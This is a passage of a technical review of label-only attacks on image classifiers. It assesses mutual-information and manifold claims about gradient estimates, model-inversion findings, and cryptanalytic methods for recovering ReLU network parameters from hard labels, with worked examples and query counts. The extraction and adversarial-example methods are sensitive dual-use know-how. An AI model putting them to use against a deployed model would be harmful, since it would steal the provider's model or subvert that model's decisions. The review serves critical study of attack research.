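To study how the limit depends on dimension, Garcia and colleagues use a simple data model that Schmidt and colleagues devised for research on robust training. Each data point belongs to class +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each of its d values is the class plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ = c₁d^(1/4), where c₁ is a constant. The classifier's weights are the average of the training examples after each is multiplied by its class, and its output is the sign of the weighted sum of an input's values. The sign of each weight, g, stands in for one entry of the gradient.

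For one value x of a data point, the mutual information is

I = 2∫p(+1, x) log₂[p(+1, x) / (p(+1)p(x))] dx + 2∫p(−1, x) log₂[p(−1, x) / (p(−1)p(x))] dx,

with both integrals over positive x. The factor of 2 accounts for negative x, by symmetry. The joint probability p(+1, x) is half the height at x of a normal curve centred on 1, and p(−1, x) is half the height of one centred on −1.

Garcia and colleagues computed the average per dimension for d from 5 to 2,000, and it fell as d rose. They take this as support for their hypothesis that lower-dimensional versions of the data can give higher mutual information. The table gives exact values of the same integral, with c₁ = 0.5 as in the preprint. Its last column sums over the dimensions as if they were independent, as the paper does, although they share a class label.

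| Dimensions | Noise σ | Bits per dimension | Bits in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 1.58 | 0.074 | 7.4 |
| 2,000 | 3.34 | 0.022 | 43 |

The total rises with d, as Garcia and colleagues acknowledge, but for large d it grows only like √d. The data-processing inequality limits the total, so in this model the limit is higher in more dimensions.

Each dimension contributes fewer bits as d grows only because the noise is assumed to grow with d. If σ stayed at 1, each dimension would contribute about 0.12 bits regardless of d. Schmidt and colleagues let the noise grow because they wanted a problem that a classifier could learn from one example but could learn robustly only from many. But an attacker who searches fewer directions doesn't change the noise in the data or the trained model. Keeping 100 of the 2,000 dimensions leaves each at 0.022 bits, for a total of 2.2.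 Averaging the values in groups of 20, which is closer to what a coarse image grid does, gives 0.12 bits per group, but the 100 groups together have only 12 bits, compared with 43 for the original values.

### What the formula leaves out

The joint probabilities in the formula are correct for a classifier trained on a single example, when x is one value of that example. The formula therefore measures how much the model's gradient reveals about its only training example, not how much an attacker learns about the shape of a manifold, which this data model fixes in advance.

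The formula also cannot be used to compare standard models with robust ones. The attack strength the model must withstand, ε, affects the formula only through the number of training examples, n. Garcia and colleagues use n as the number of slices when they approximate the integral numerically. More slices make the approximation more accurate but do not change the integral's true value.

This probably explains a difference between the two versions of the paper. In the preprint, robust settings with more training points gave higher mutual information, so Garcia and colleagues suggested that robust models might leak more. The 2023 calculation uses far more slices, and its curves for ε = 0, 0.18 and 0.25 nearly coincide.

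Including the extra training examples properly would reverse the preprint's result. With 2,000 dimensions and 100 examples, each weight would be positive about 99.9% of the time. Its sign would then have an entropy of 0.015 bits, so it could carry at most 0.015 bits of information, less than the 0.022 bits it carries with one example.

### Linear models fitted to attack queries

Garcia and colleagues next looked for signs of the Markov chain in real attacks. They ran HopSkipJumpAttack on 500 CIFAR-10 images and used LIME, a method for explaining a classifier's decisions, to fit a linear model to the queries from each stage of the attack. The linear model's coefficients show which pixels seem to affect the label, and its R² score is the share of the variation in the classifier's answers that it explains.

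They repeated this with reduced-dimension versions of the attack, which they call BiLN after bilinear interpolation. These search a coarse grid, as QEBA's first version does. BiLN 4, for example, uses a 4 by 4 grid of colour blocks. The table gives averages over the whole attack for a standard network and for one trained to resist adversarial examples.

| Search | R², standard | R², adversarially trained | Success, standard | Success, adversarially trained |
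|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 0.263 | 0.259 | 100% | 27.2% |
| BiLN 16 | 0.368 | 0.363 | 98.4% | 29.8% |
| BiLN 8 | 0.622 | 0.624 | 82.6% | 22.4% |
| BiLN 4 | 0.759 | 0.779 | 47.2% | 13.0% |

An attack succeeds here if it finds an adversarial example within 40,000 queries while changing each pixel value by at most 0.031. In one illustrated case, the coefficients from the first stage showed the rough outline of a ship. Garcia and colleagues conclude that an attacker can learn an image's meaningful features from labels alone, and that the chain is therefore a reasonable assumption.

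Having fewer free directions could produce better fits even if the data manifold played no role. The grid in BiLN 4 has 48 directions, counting three colours, while the full image has 3,072. On a flat boundary, averaging 200 labels sampled in the 48-dimensional space gives a cosine similarity of about 0.85 to the part of the gradient inside that space, compared with 0.20 to the whole gradient when the labels are sampled in the full space. This difference would appear even if the gradient looked nothing like a natural image.

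The R² values are harder to interpret because Garcia and colleagues calculate them on the same queries they used to fit the linear model, and choose the weighting of those queries to maximise R². With many random probes at a flat boundary, a linear function can explain only about 64% of the variation in yes-or-no labels. Some reported scores are close to 1, so they probably include overfitting. A test on new queries would show how well the linear model predicts labels it was not fitted to.

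Even a perfect linear fit would show only that a plane approximates the boundary well near one image. It would not establish the Markov chain, which requires that the estimates add no information about the manifold once the true gradient is known. The experiment did not test this requirement.

### Attacks that search a coarser grid

Garcia and colleagues also used the R² score to control an adaptive version of their attack, DynBiLN. It starts on a coarse grid and uses the first fitted coefficients to choose its initial directions. When R² falls more than 30% (for CIFAR-10) or 50% (for ImageNet) below the best score for the current grid, DynBiLN doubles the grid's width and height. This lets the attack begin with a small, efficient search and add detail later.

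The main experiments used 200 images from each dataset, 25,000 queries per image and the same limit of 0.031 per pixel value. Two measures served as substitutes for distance from the manifold:

- The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of images. It passes both through an image network, fits a normal distribution to each set's features and measures how far apart the two distributions are.
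- Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) compares each altered image with its original through a network's features, and correlates with human judgements of visual similarity.

For both, a higher value means a larger difference. The table's success column gives the area under the curve of success rate against queries. It appears to be scaled to the best attack, since RayS scores 1 on every network.

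| Network | Search | FID | LPIPS | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | Full image | 0.238 | 0.506 | 0.967 |
| | BiLN 16 | 0.088 | 0.538 | 0.950 |
| | DynBiLN | 0.030 | 0.581 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | Full image | 0.253 | 0.683 | 0.537 |
| | BiLN 16 | 0.074 | 0.623 | 0.720 |
| | DynBiLN | 0.030 | 0.651 | 0.607 |
| ImageNet, standard | Full image | 1.989 | 0.513 | 0.832 |
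| | BiLN 16 | 0.411 | 0.765 | 0.890 |
| | DynBiLN | 0.716 | 0.772 | 0.905 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | Full image | 1.541 | 0.480 | 0.344 |
| | BiLN 16 | 0.312 | 0.696 | 0.777 |
| | DynBiLN | 0.657 | 0.725 | 0.774 |

Restricting the attack to a coarse search substantially increased its success on the adversarially trained ImageNet network, so a coarse search is worth including when testing such networks. The same restriction reduced success on the standard CIFAR-10 network. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and suggest that adversarial examples may be rarer close to the manifold.

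FID fell in every comparison in the table, but it rose in some results outside it. Using a 64 by 64 grid instead of the full search raised HopSkipJumpAttack's FID from 1.989 to 2.871 on one ImageNet network and from 1.541 to 2.567 on the other. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, Sign-OPT's FID was 0.023 with the full search, 0.252 on a 4 by 4 grid and 0.001 on a 16 by 16 grid. The smallest grid did worst, so fewer dimensions do not reliably lead to images closer to the manifold.

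### Why the image measures disagree

LPIPS rose with BiLN 16 and DynBiLN on three of the four networks, so by this measure the altered images were farther from their originals. Garcia and colleagues discount the increases because they lie within the standard deviation of the original attack's scores, but that standard deviation describes how much individual images differ, not how uncertain the average is. On the standard ImageNet network, the average rose from 0.513 to 0.765, which would be about seven standard errors even if only 100 images counted for each attack.

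FID and LPIPS also rank other attacks differently. In a supplementary test on 500 CIFAR-10 images, BiLN 8 had an FID of 0.035 and an LPIPS of 0.735 against an adversarially trained network. An attack with full access to the gradient, designed to keep LPIPS low, had a higher FID (0.120) but a lower LPIPS (0.470). At most one of these rankings can match the true distances from the manifold.

FID is also hard to estimate from 200 images. The usual version compares 2,048 features, and estimating their covariances requires at least as many images. The preprint used only 100 images, so it switched to a layer with 64 features. The 2023 paper does not state which layer it used. Even with 64 features, FID requires estimating 2,080 variances and covariances from a small sample.

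Some of the sampling error should cancel because each altered image has a matching original. A fall from 0.238 to 0.030 is probably real, but Garcia and colleagues give no error ranges, so a difference between 0.001 and 0.002 means little. They also compute FID only on images where the attack succeeded within the limit. In the 500-image test on the standard network, BiLN 4 succeeded on fewer than half the images and the full search succeeded on all of them, so their FID scores were computed on different sets of images.

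A low FID might come from the grid instead of the labels, because enlarging a coarse grid produces smooth changes even when the attacker chooses the directions at random. An experimenter could test this by altering the same images with random smooth patterns of the same size and computing their FID. If that FID were just as low, the labels would not have contributed to the original result. Garcia and colleagues did not report this control, so their FID results do not show that the attacker obtained manifold information from the model.

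### Do adversarially trained models leak more?

Garcia and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes gradient estimates less variable, and that a coarse search can exploit a model's robustness. To test this, they measured the distance between the true gradient and the attack's first estimate, divided by the number of pixels. They call this the gradient deviation.

| Search on CIFAR-10 | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
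|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack, full image | 5.42 | 5.46 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack, BiLN 4 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack, BiLN 16 | 3.83 | 3.85 |
| Sign-OPT, full image | 0.12 | 0.84 |

For HopSkipJumpAttack, adversarial training made almost no difference. For Sign-OPT, the average deviation was higher on the adversarially trained network, but it varied widely (standard deviation 1.16). Neither result supports the claim that robust models leak more. The R² scores were also nearly equal on the two kinds of network for every grid.

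The measure is unsuitable because it depends on the lengths of the vectors, and labels never reveal the gradient's length. A calculation suggests that it mostly recorded the length of the estimate. When every pixel value can change by the same maximum amount, HopSkipJumpAttack uses only the signs of its estimate. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, those signs form a list of 3,072 plus and minus ones, which has a length of √3,072, or 55.4. Dividing by the photograph's 1,024 pixels gives 0.0541. If the table is in hundredths, this is almost exactly the reported 5.42, whatever the true gradient was.

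The lower figures for the coarse grids fit the same explanation. Smooth enlargement fills the gaps with values between plus and minus one, which shortens a random pattern by about a third, to roughly 3.6. The apparent improvement from 5.42 to 3.72 may therefore not reflect greater accuracy. Using cosine similarity would have avoided this problem.

The success rates are better evidence that the networks differ. BiLN 16 helped much more on the adversarially trained networks than on the standard ones, as it would if robust models' gradients contained more smooth patterns. But the standard networks were already easy to fool, so there was less room for improvement, and this evidence is suggestive at best.

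### Gradients that resemble images

Researchers with full access to a model have found clearer evidence that its gradient can reflect the data. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) reviews this work. Tsipras and colleagues first noticed that the gradients of adversarially trained models highlight features that people recognise. Santurkar, Engstrom and colleagues then generated simple images by repeatedly following the gradient of a robust classifier that had not been trained to generate images.

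Srinivas and colleagues explain this by splitting the gradient into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. A model is robust off the manifold if perpendicular noise changes its output much less than general noise does. They prove that, for very small noise, this is equivalent to the gradient lying close to the manifold. For example, if the gradient is (3, 4) and the manifold runs along the first axis, the perpendicular part has 16/25 of the gradient's squared length and accounts for the same share of the model's response to noise.

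This share matters to a label-only attacker who searches along the manifold. Suppose natural variation around a CIFAR-10 photograph spans 50 directions, and these contain 80% of the gradient's squared length. By the subspace formula from the previous section, the attacker would then need about 49 times fewer labels at low accuracy than in the full space. But the attacker would have to know the 50 directions beforehand. One gradient estimate supplies only one direction, so mapping the manifold would take estimates at many points.

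The theory also implies that even an exact gradient can reveal only part of the data's structure. Srinivas and colleagues distinguish the data manifold from the signal manifold, which covers only the parts of the data that bear on the class. In photographs of cats and dogs with unrelated backgrounds, the signal is the animal and not the background. They prove that an ideal classifier's gradient lies on the signal manifold, so it contains no information about how the backgrounds vary. They hypothesize that the same is true of real robust models, and support this with experiments on several training methods.

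*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) tested a similar distinction with images that contained a handwritten digit in one block and an uninformative square in another. The gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted the digit and suppressed the square, but those of standard networks often did not. On a variant called BlockMNIST-Top, the gradients of standard networks also highlighted the digit. Which block the gradient highlights therefore depends on the data as well as the training method.

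An attacker who sees only labels gets a very noisy estimate of these patterns. When the attacker uses 700 labels to search all directions of an ImageNet photograph, only about 0.3% of the estimate's squared length lies along the true gradient. If the search were restricted to an 8-by-8 colour grid, the same number of labels would give a cosine similarity of about 0.84 to the part of the gradient that the grid can represent, but the estimate would be only eight blocks wide.

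### Faces reconstructed with full access

In a model inversion attack, an attacker tries to reconstruct recognisable examples of the classes in a model's private training data. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) studied attacks on face classifiers. The attacker has the whole model and uses its exact gradients to steer an image generator towards a particular person's face. A separate classifier, the evaluator, then predicts which person the reconstruction shows.

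Whether adversarially trained models leaked more depended on the evaluator. The table shows the share of reconstructions each evaluator identified correctly when the standard attack targeted a ResNet-152. Both evaluators judged the same images.

| Dataset and target model | Standard evaluator | Adversarially trained evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, no defence | 82.3% | 46.3% |
| FaceScrub, adversarially trained | 67.6% | 93.4% |
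| FaceScrub, more strongly adversarially trained | 43.0% | 90.1% |
| CelebA, no defence | 45.9% | 51.8% |
| CelebA, adversarially trained | 41.5% | 71.3% |
| CelebA, more strongly adversarially trained | 26.6% | 73.4% |

Adversarial training seems to protect the faces under the standard evaluator but to expose them under the adversarially trained one. Smith and colleagues do not treat either evaluator as definitive. The adversarially trained evaluator may be better at recognising visible facial structure, but it may also give higher scores to images from models that use the same kinds of feature. A third measure was the distance between reconstructions and real photographs in a face-recognition network. On FaceScrub, the reconstructions were closer to the photographs with adversarial training (0.758) than with no defence (0.806), but further away with the stronger version of adversarial training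 (0.849).

Smith and colleagues also found that weak attacks had made other defences look better than they were. When they changed the attack's loss function and raised its learning rate tenfold, the standard evaluator's identification rate rose from 10.5% to 69.2% for one defence on FaceScrub. Across a wider set of defences and training methods, a model's robustness to adversarial examples predicted how much it leaked. With the stronger attacks and the adversarially trained evaluator, a fit to only four kinds of model had a pseudo-R² of 0.740 on the others.

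This supports a link between robustness and leakage, but only weakly supports the explanation that gradients lie closer to the manifold. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) proposed that attacks work better when the gradient aligns with the images a generator can produce. It improved reconstructions by averaging gradients from several slightly altered copies of an image to suppress the part of the gradient that the generator cannot follow. But when Smith and colleagues used a measure of this alignment to predict leakage, the pseudo-R² was only 0.085 on models not used for fitting. They point out that alignment depends on the path a particular attack takes, whereas robustness does not.

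The inversion experiments show that exact gradients can expose recognisable information about training data. The attacker in these experiments never had to estimate a gradient, so they do not show how much of that information could be recovered from gradients estimated using labels.

### What a direct measurement would need

There appear to be no independent replications of the work by Garcia and colleagues, and no direct estimates of the mutual information between a real image model's data and gradients estimated from its labels. The 2021 preprint calls an FID score an estimate of this mutual information, but FID is a distance between sets of image features and cannot be converted into bits without further assumptions.

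The closest direct measurement, in *Real-Time Privacy Risk Measurement with Privacy Tokens for Gradient Leakage* (2025), concerns a different gradient, the parameter gradient produced during training. The paper compares the mutual information between gradients and the data that produced them with the mutual information between gradients and other data. When the difference was smaller, an attacker's reconstructions of the training images were worse.

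Researchers could adapt this comparison to hard labels by training many models on different datasets, attacking each with the same number of queries, and testing whether the gradient estimates identify each model's dataset. All the attacks would have to use the same starting images and grid, so that only the labels could reveal the dataset. Replacing the labels with coin flips should reduce the accuracy of identification to chance.

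## Can labels alone reveal the whole model?

A boundary normal describes the model at one input, and an attacker needs much more to copy the model. The attacker may build a substitute, a model that returns the same label as the original on most inputs, or try to recover the parameters, the numbers the model learned in training. Labels alone can't reveal the parameters completely, because some changes to the parameters, such as rescaling, leave every label the same. For a linear classifier, one normal is almost enough to recover the parameters. For neural networks, researchers have recovered parameters from labels only when the networks were small and the attacker had unusual freedom in choosing inputs.

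### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and returns a label that depends on the sign of the total. Its boundary is flat, so one boundary point and one accurate normal determine all of it.

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) considers a spammer who wants to get a message past a filter with the smallest penalty for changing it. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and can query the filter with any others. Lowd and Meek proved that if the filter is linear, its features vary continuously and each unit of change in a feature adds a fixed penalty, the spammer can get as close as desired to the smallest total penalty with a manageable number of queries. The change with the smallest penalty alters only one feature, the one with the largest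 weight relative to its penalty per unit.

For example, the filter from the first section accepts an input when 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 is positive. If the size of a move is the sum of the changes to both features, an attacker at (0, 0) can reach the boundary with the smallest move by raising only x₂, by 1.25. Raising only x₁ would take a change of 1.67, and moving along the normal would take a total change of 1.40.

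An attacker can also recover all the weights, up to a common factor. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* describes a simple method. From a point on the boundary, the attacker changes one feature, then uses binary search to find how far a second feature must change to return to the boundary. The two distances give the ratio of the weights. At the filter's boundary point (1, 0.5), raising x₁ by 0.4 requires lowering x₂ by 0.3, so the second weight is 0.4/0.3, or 4/3, times the first. If the first weight is set to 1, the second is 4/3, and the boundary point gives a bias of −5/3. These are the original filter's weights and bias divided by 3, so the copy returns the same labels everywhere.

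For an input with 3,072 values, this takes 3,071 binary searches, plus up to two queries per value to find the signs of the weights. With 40 queries per search, the total is about 129,000 queries, and each search narrows its interval to about a trillionth of its starting length. Averaging random probes would take about 5 quadrillion queries to estimate the normal's direction to even one part in a million. Copying a model requires very precise normals, so averaging is unsuitable for it.

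Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, applied Lowd and Meek's attack to model extraction. They extended it to some classifiers with curved boundaries by converting each input into new features in which the boundary is flat. The attacker must be able to convert inputs to these features and back, which rules out one of the most common kinds of support vector machine.

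### Substitutes trained on labels

Tramèr and colleagues also tested attacks that train a new model on the target's answers. One version uses line searches to collect inputs near the boundary. Another, based on active learning, uses a partly trained model to help choose the next queries. These methods don't require a linear target, but they aim to match the target's labels and may not recover its parameters.

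A copied model can give nearly all the same labels as the original and still have substantial errors in its scores. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* reports a test in which the copy agreed with the original on 99.98% of a million random inputs, but the calculated upper limit on its score error was 0.13, after allowing for rescaling. A more precise binary search reduced that limit to about 0.0001, while agreement could rise by at most 0.02 percentage points. Agreement also depends on the choice of test inputs, because two models can agree on nearly all random noise and disagree on photographs.

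### What a bend in the boundary reveals

Most work on recovering parameters from labels concerns ReLU networks. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a bias, and outputs the result if positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit's result crosses zero, the network behaves like a linear classifier and its boundary is flat. One boundary point and its normal therefore describe only one flat piece of the boundary.

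The boundary usually bends where a hidden unit switches between active and inactive. When a unit in the first layer becomes active, it adds a multiple of its weights to the gradient. The attacker sees only the directions of the gradients on the two sides of the bend, not their lengths, so one bend is not enough to determine the weights. But the two flat pieces of the boundary meet along a crease, and every direction along the crease is perpendicular to the unit's weights. A second bend caused by the same unit elsewhere usually supplies the missing information.

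Suppose an input has three values and a hidden unit has weights (1, 1, 1). At one bend in the decision boundary, the gradient changes from (1, 0, 0) to (2, 1, 1), and the crease runs along (0, −1, 1). At another, the gradient changes from (0, 1, 0) to (1, 2, 1), and the crease runs along (1, 0, −1). The only direction perpendicular to both creases is (1, 1, 1), so the attacker has found the weights up to a scale factor.

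That factor could be negative, because (−1, −1, −1) is perpendicular to the same creases, so the attacker still has to find out on which side of the crease the unit is active. The attacker also has to work out which creases belong to the same unit. The attacker can test this by checking whether the creases fit into one flat switching surface, since creases from different units almost never do when there are many input values.

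Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate its output for any input and treat that output as the input to the second layer. The switching surfaces of second-layer units, which are bent in the original input space, are flat in this new space. The attacker repeats the procedure layer by layer, and any error in an early layer affects all the later ones.

### Networks with up to four hidden units

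*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presents what it calls the first attack that can, in theory, recover a ReLU network from labels alone. The attack measures many flat pieces of the decision boundary as if each belonged to a linear classifier. For a network with n hidden units, n + 1 suitable pieces contain all the information needed to recover it. For example, if a network has one hidden layer and only one unit is active on a piece, the normal to that piece is parallel to that unit's weight vector.

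The attacker can't see which units are active, so the attack tries the possible combinations and discards copies that contradict the measurements. The table shows each network's results with the more precise of the two binary searches tested.

| Target | Hidden units | Parameters | Queries | Largest parameter error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to distinguish two handwritten digits | 2 | 1,573 | About 1.3 million | 0.0000001 to 0.0001 |
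| Trained to distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes | 2 | 6,149 | About 5 million | 0.00002 to 0.0001 |
| Untrained, with 25,120 input values | 4 | 100,489 | About 107 million | 0.0000001 |

Each attack took at most several hours on one processor core. The attacker knew the architecture, meaning the number and size of the layers, and could submit any real numbers as input. The target used 64-bit arithmetic and returned one of two labels.

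The largest parameter count makes the attack look more scalable than it is, because all but nine of the 100,489 parameters are weights between the input and four hidden units. The number of queries grows like

d · 2ⁿ · log₂(1/ε),

where d is the number of input values and ε is the precision of the binary search. The computing time grows like n · 2^(n² + n + k) for k hidden layers. With ten hidden units in one layer, that is already about 10³⁴ steps.

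### A network with 832 hidden units

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, avoided this search by following the boundary until it bends. They presented the method at the Eurocrypt cryptography conference in 2025. "Polynomial time" means that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size, instead of doubling with each extra unit. (They also describe the number of queries in the earlier attack as polynomial, but its formula contains 2ⁿ.)

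The attack finds a unit's active side by following the boundary in both directions from a bend until a unit in a later layer switches. An active unit usually makes the values in later layers change faster, so the next switch tends to come sooner on its active side. In the middle layers, these values changed about 1.2 times as fast on the active side, on average. Any one comparison can be wrong, so the attack takes a majority vote over many bends. Reaching 99% confidence takes about 1,000 votes if each is right 55% of the time, and about 100 if each is right 65% of the time.

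The target was a CIFAR-10 network with 935,370 parameters and 832 units in four hidden layers. It classified 52% of test images correctly, which is typical for this simple type of network but far below modern image models. The attack recovered most units' weights to at least 18 bits of precision and found every sign. Recovering the weights took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine with GPU support, and Carlini and colleagues estimate about 8.5 hours for the signs.

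But Carlini and colleagues tested the steps separately and did not run a complete attack using only labels. When attacking each layer, they assumed that all earlier layers had been recovered perfectly. They calculated boundary normals from the network's parameters instead of measuring them with queries. They also left out the time needed to group the bends by unit, which would have taken weeks with their simple method.

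The paper doesn't give a total number of queries, but we can estimate it roughly. With 40 queries per binary search, measuring the two normals at a bend takes about 250,000 queries. The deeper layers can require millions of bends, and every million would take about 250 billion queries, or about eight years at 1,000 queries per second.

### Units that never switch

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found a gap in the claim that hard-label model extraction takes polynomial time. The attacker can recover a unit's weights only by finding inputs where the unit switches between active and inactive. They trained 20-layer networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then gave them random inputs. The rarest switches became exponentially rarer in deeper layers. If a unit is inactive for only one input in a billion, the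 attacker may need roughly a billion inputs to see it switch.

The copy can omit a unit that is always inactive, because its output is always zero. Leaving out an always-active unit causes errors in every later layer, which can stop the attack. Ito and colleagues solved this by using bends from the next layer. An always-active unit behaves linearly, so its weights combine with those of the next layer, and the attacker can estimate their joint effect. The copy may have different parameters, but it returns the same labels as long as the unit stays active.

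This weakens the claim that the attack can recover the exact parameters of any ReLU network in polynomial time. It gives a provider less protection, because a copy that differs from the original only on inputs that almost never occur would be as useful as an exact one.

### The first complete attacks on trained networks

In September 2026, Ito and colleagues reported what they believe is the first complete label-only extraction of trained ReLU networks with several hidden layers. Carlini and colleagues had already added a complete demonstration to a later version of their paper, but according to Ito and colleagues, it targeted an artificial network whose weights were not learned from data.

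The new attack finds the signs without further queries. On the active side of a bend, the unit contributes to the boundary normal, so the normal tends to align more strongly with the unit's weights, pointing either along them or opposite to them. Under simplifying assumptions, the average squared cosine similarity between the normal and the weights is about three times as large on the active side as on the inactive side. About 45 bends should then be enough for a clear result.

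Ito and colleagues tested this method on a network with five hidden layers of 128 units, using 50 bends per unit and exact values for everything already recovered. In the second to fifth layers, the method identified 506 of 510 signs correctly, compared with 337 for the walking method. A further check corrected the remaining four.

The complete attack, which had no such exact values, worked on much smaller networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units, trained to classify handwritten digits or clothing. It recovered every unit except those that were never or almost never active. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 Gaussian noise inputs, but this does not show how often they would agree on actual images.

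The attack collected 400,000 bends for each six-layer network. Copying a network's roughly 14,000 parameters would take around 25 billion queries if the attacker measured every normal by binary search, as described earlier.

Other papers from 2026 make individual steps faster or more reliable. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) replaces the slow grouping of bends and reports a speed-up of several orders of magnitude. *Normal Alignment* (2026) also uses boundary normals to find the signs and reports more accurate votes than the walking method.

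### How many labels must a copy take?

The counting argument behind both Głuch and Urbanke's bound and the minimum for estimating one direction also applies to a model's parameters. Specifying 100,000 independent parameters to 32 bits each takes 3.2 million bits, so it requires at least 3.2 million binary labels. With ten possible labels, each label can carry up to 3.3 bits, which lowers the minimum to about 960,000 labels.

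The network with 100,489 parameters took 107 million queries, about 33 times the binary minimum. Much of the excess comes from measuring the same flat pieces repeatedly. The attack starts from up to 128 boundary points, although five suitable pieces would be enough for four hidden units. A six-layer network would take an estimated 25 billion queries, more than 50,000 times the binary minimum, so better algorithms may be able to use far fewer.

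The minimum applies when every bit of every parameter is unknown and matters. Rescaling makes one parameter per hidden unit redundant, and the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary, but these redundancies lower the minimum only slightly. For a layer of 256 units, the arbitrary order removes only about 1,700 bits. Prior knowledge can lower the minimum far more. If the provider stores each parameter in 4 bits and the attacker knows this, the minimum for 100,000 parameters falls to 400,000 binary labels. If the target is a slightly modified public model, the attacker needs to learn only the modifications.

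The count also ignores computing time and the difficulty of finding informative queries. An attacker might have enough labels to determine the parameters in principle but be unable to compute them, as happens with the exhaustive search once a network has more than a few hidden units. A substitute that agrees with the model on most inputs may need far fewer bits than an exact copy.

### How far this is from deployed models

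ResNet-50, the image network in many of the attacks above, has about 25 million parameters. Recovering them at 32 bits each would require at least 800 million binary labels, or about 80 million labels if there were 1,000 classes and every label provided the maximum ten bits. By comparison, HopSkipJumpAttack used at most 25,000 queries to find an adversarial example.

Limited precision is another obstacle. In one test on a network with four hidden units and 2,048 input values, a binary search 100 times as precise reduced the largest parameter error from about 0.0007 to 0.000005 with only 14% more queries. An attacker who can submit only ordinary image files cannot refine the search this way, because pixel values are rounded and a binary search along one of them gives at most eight bits.

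The methods also rely on flat pieces and sharp bends, which networks with smooth activation functions don't have. Most of the demonstrations used fully connected networks, in which every unit receives all the values from the previous layer, while deployed image models usually use convolutions or attention. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* extends the approach to LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from the 1990s. The attacks described here also assume that the attacker knows the architecture. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, both from September 2026, aim to remove that assumption.
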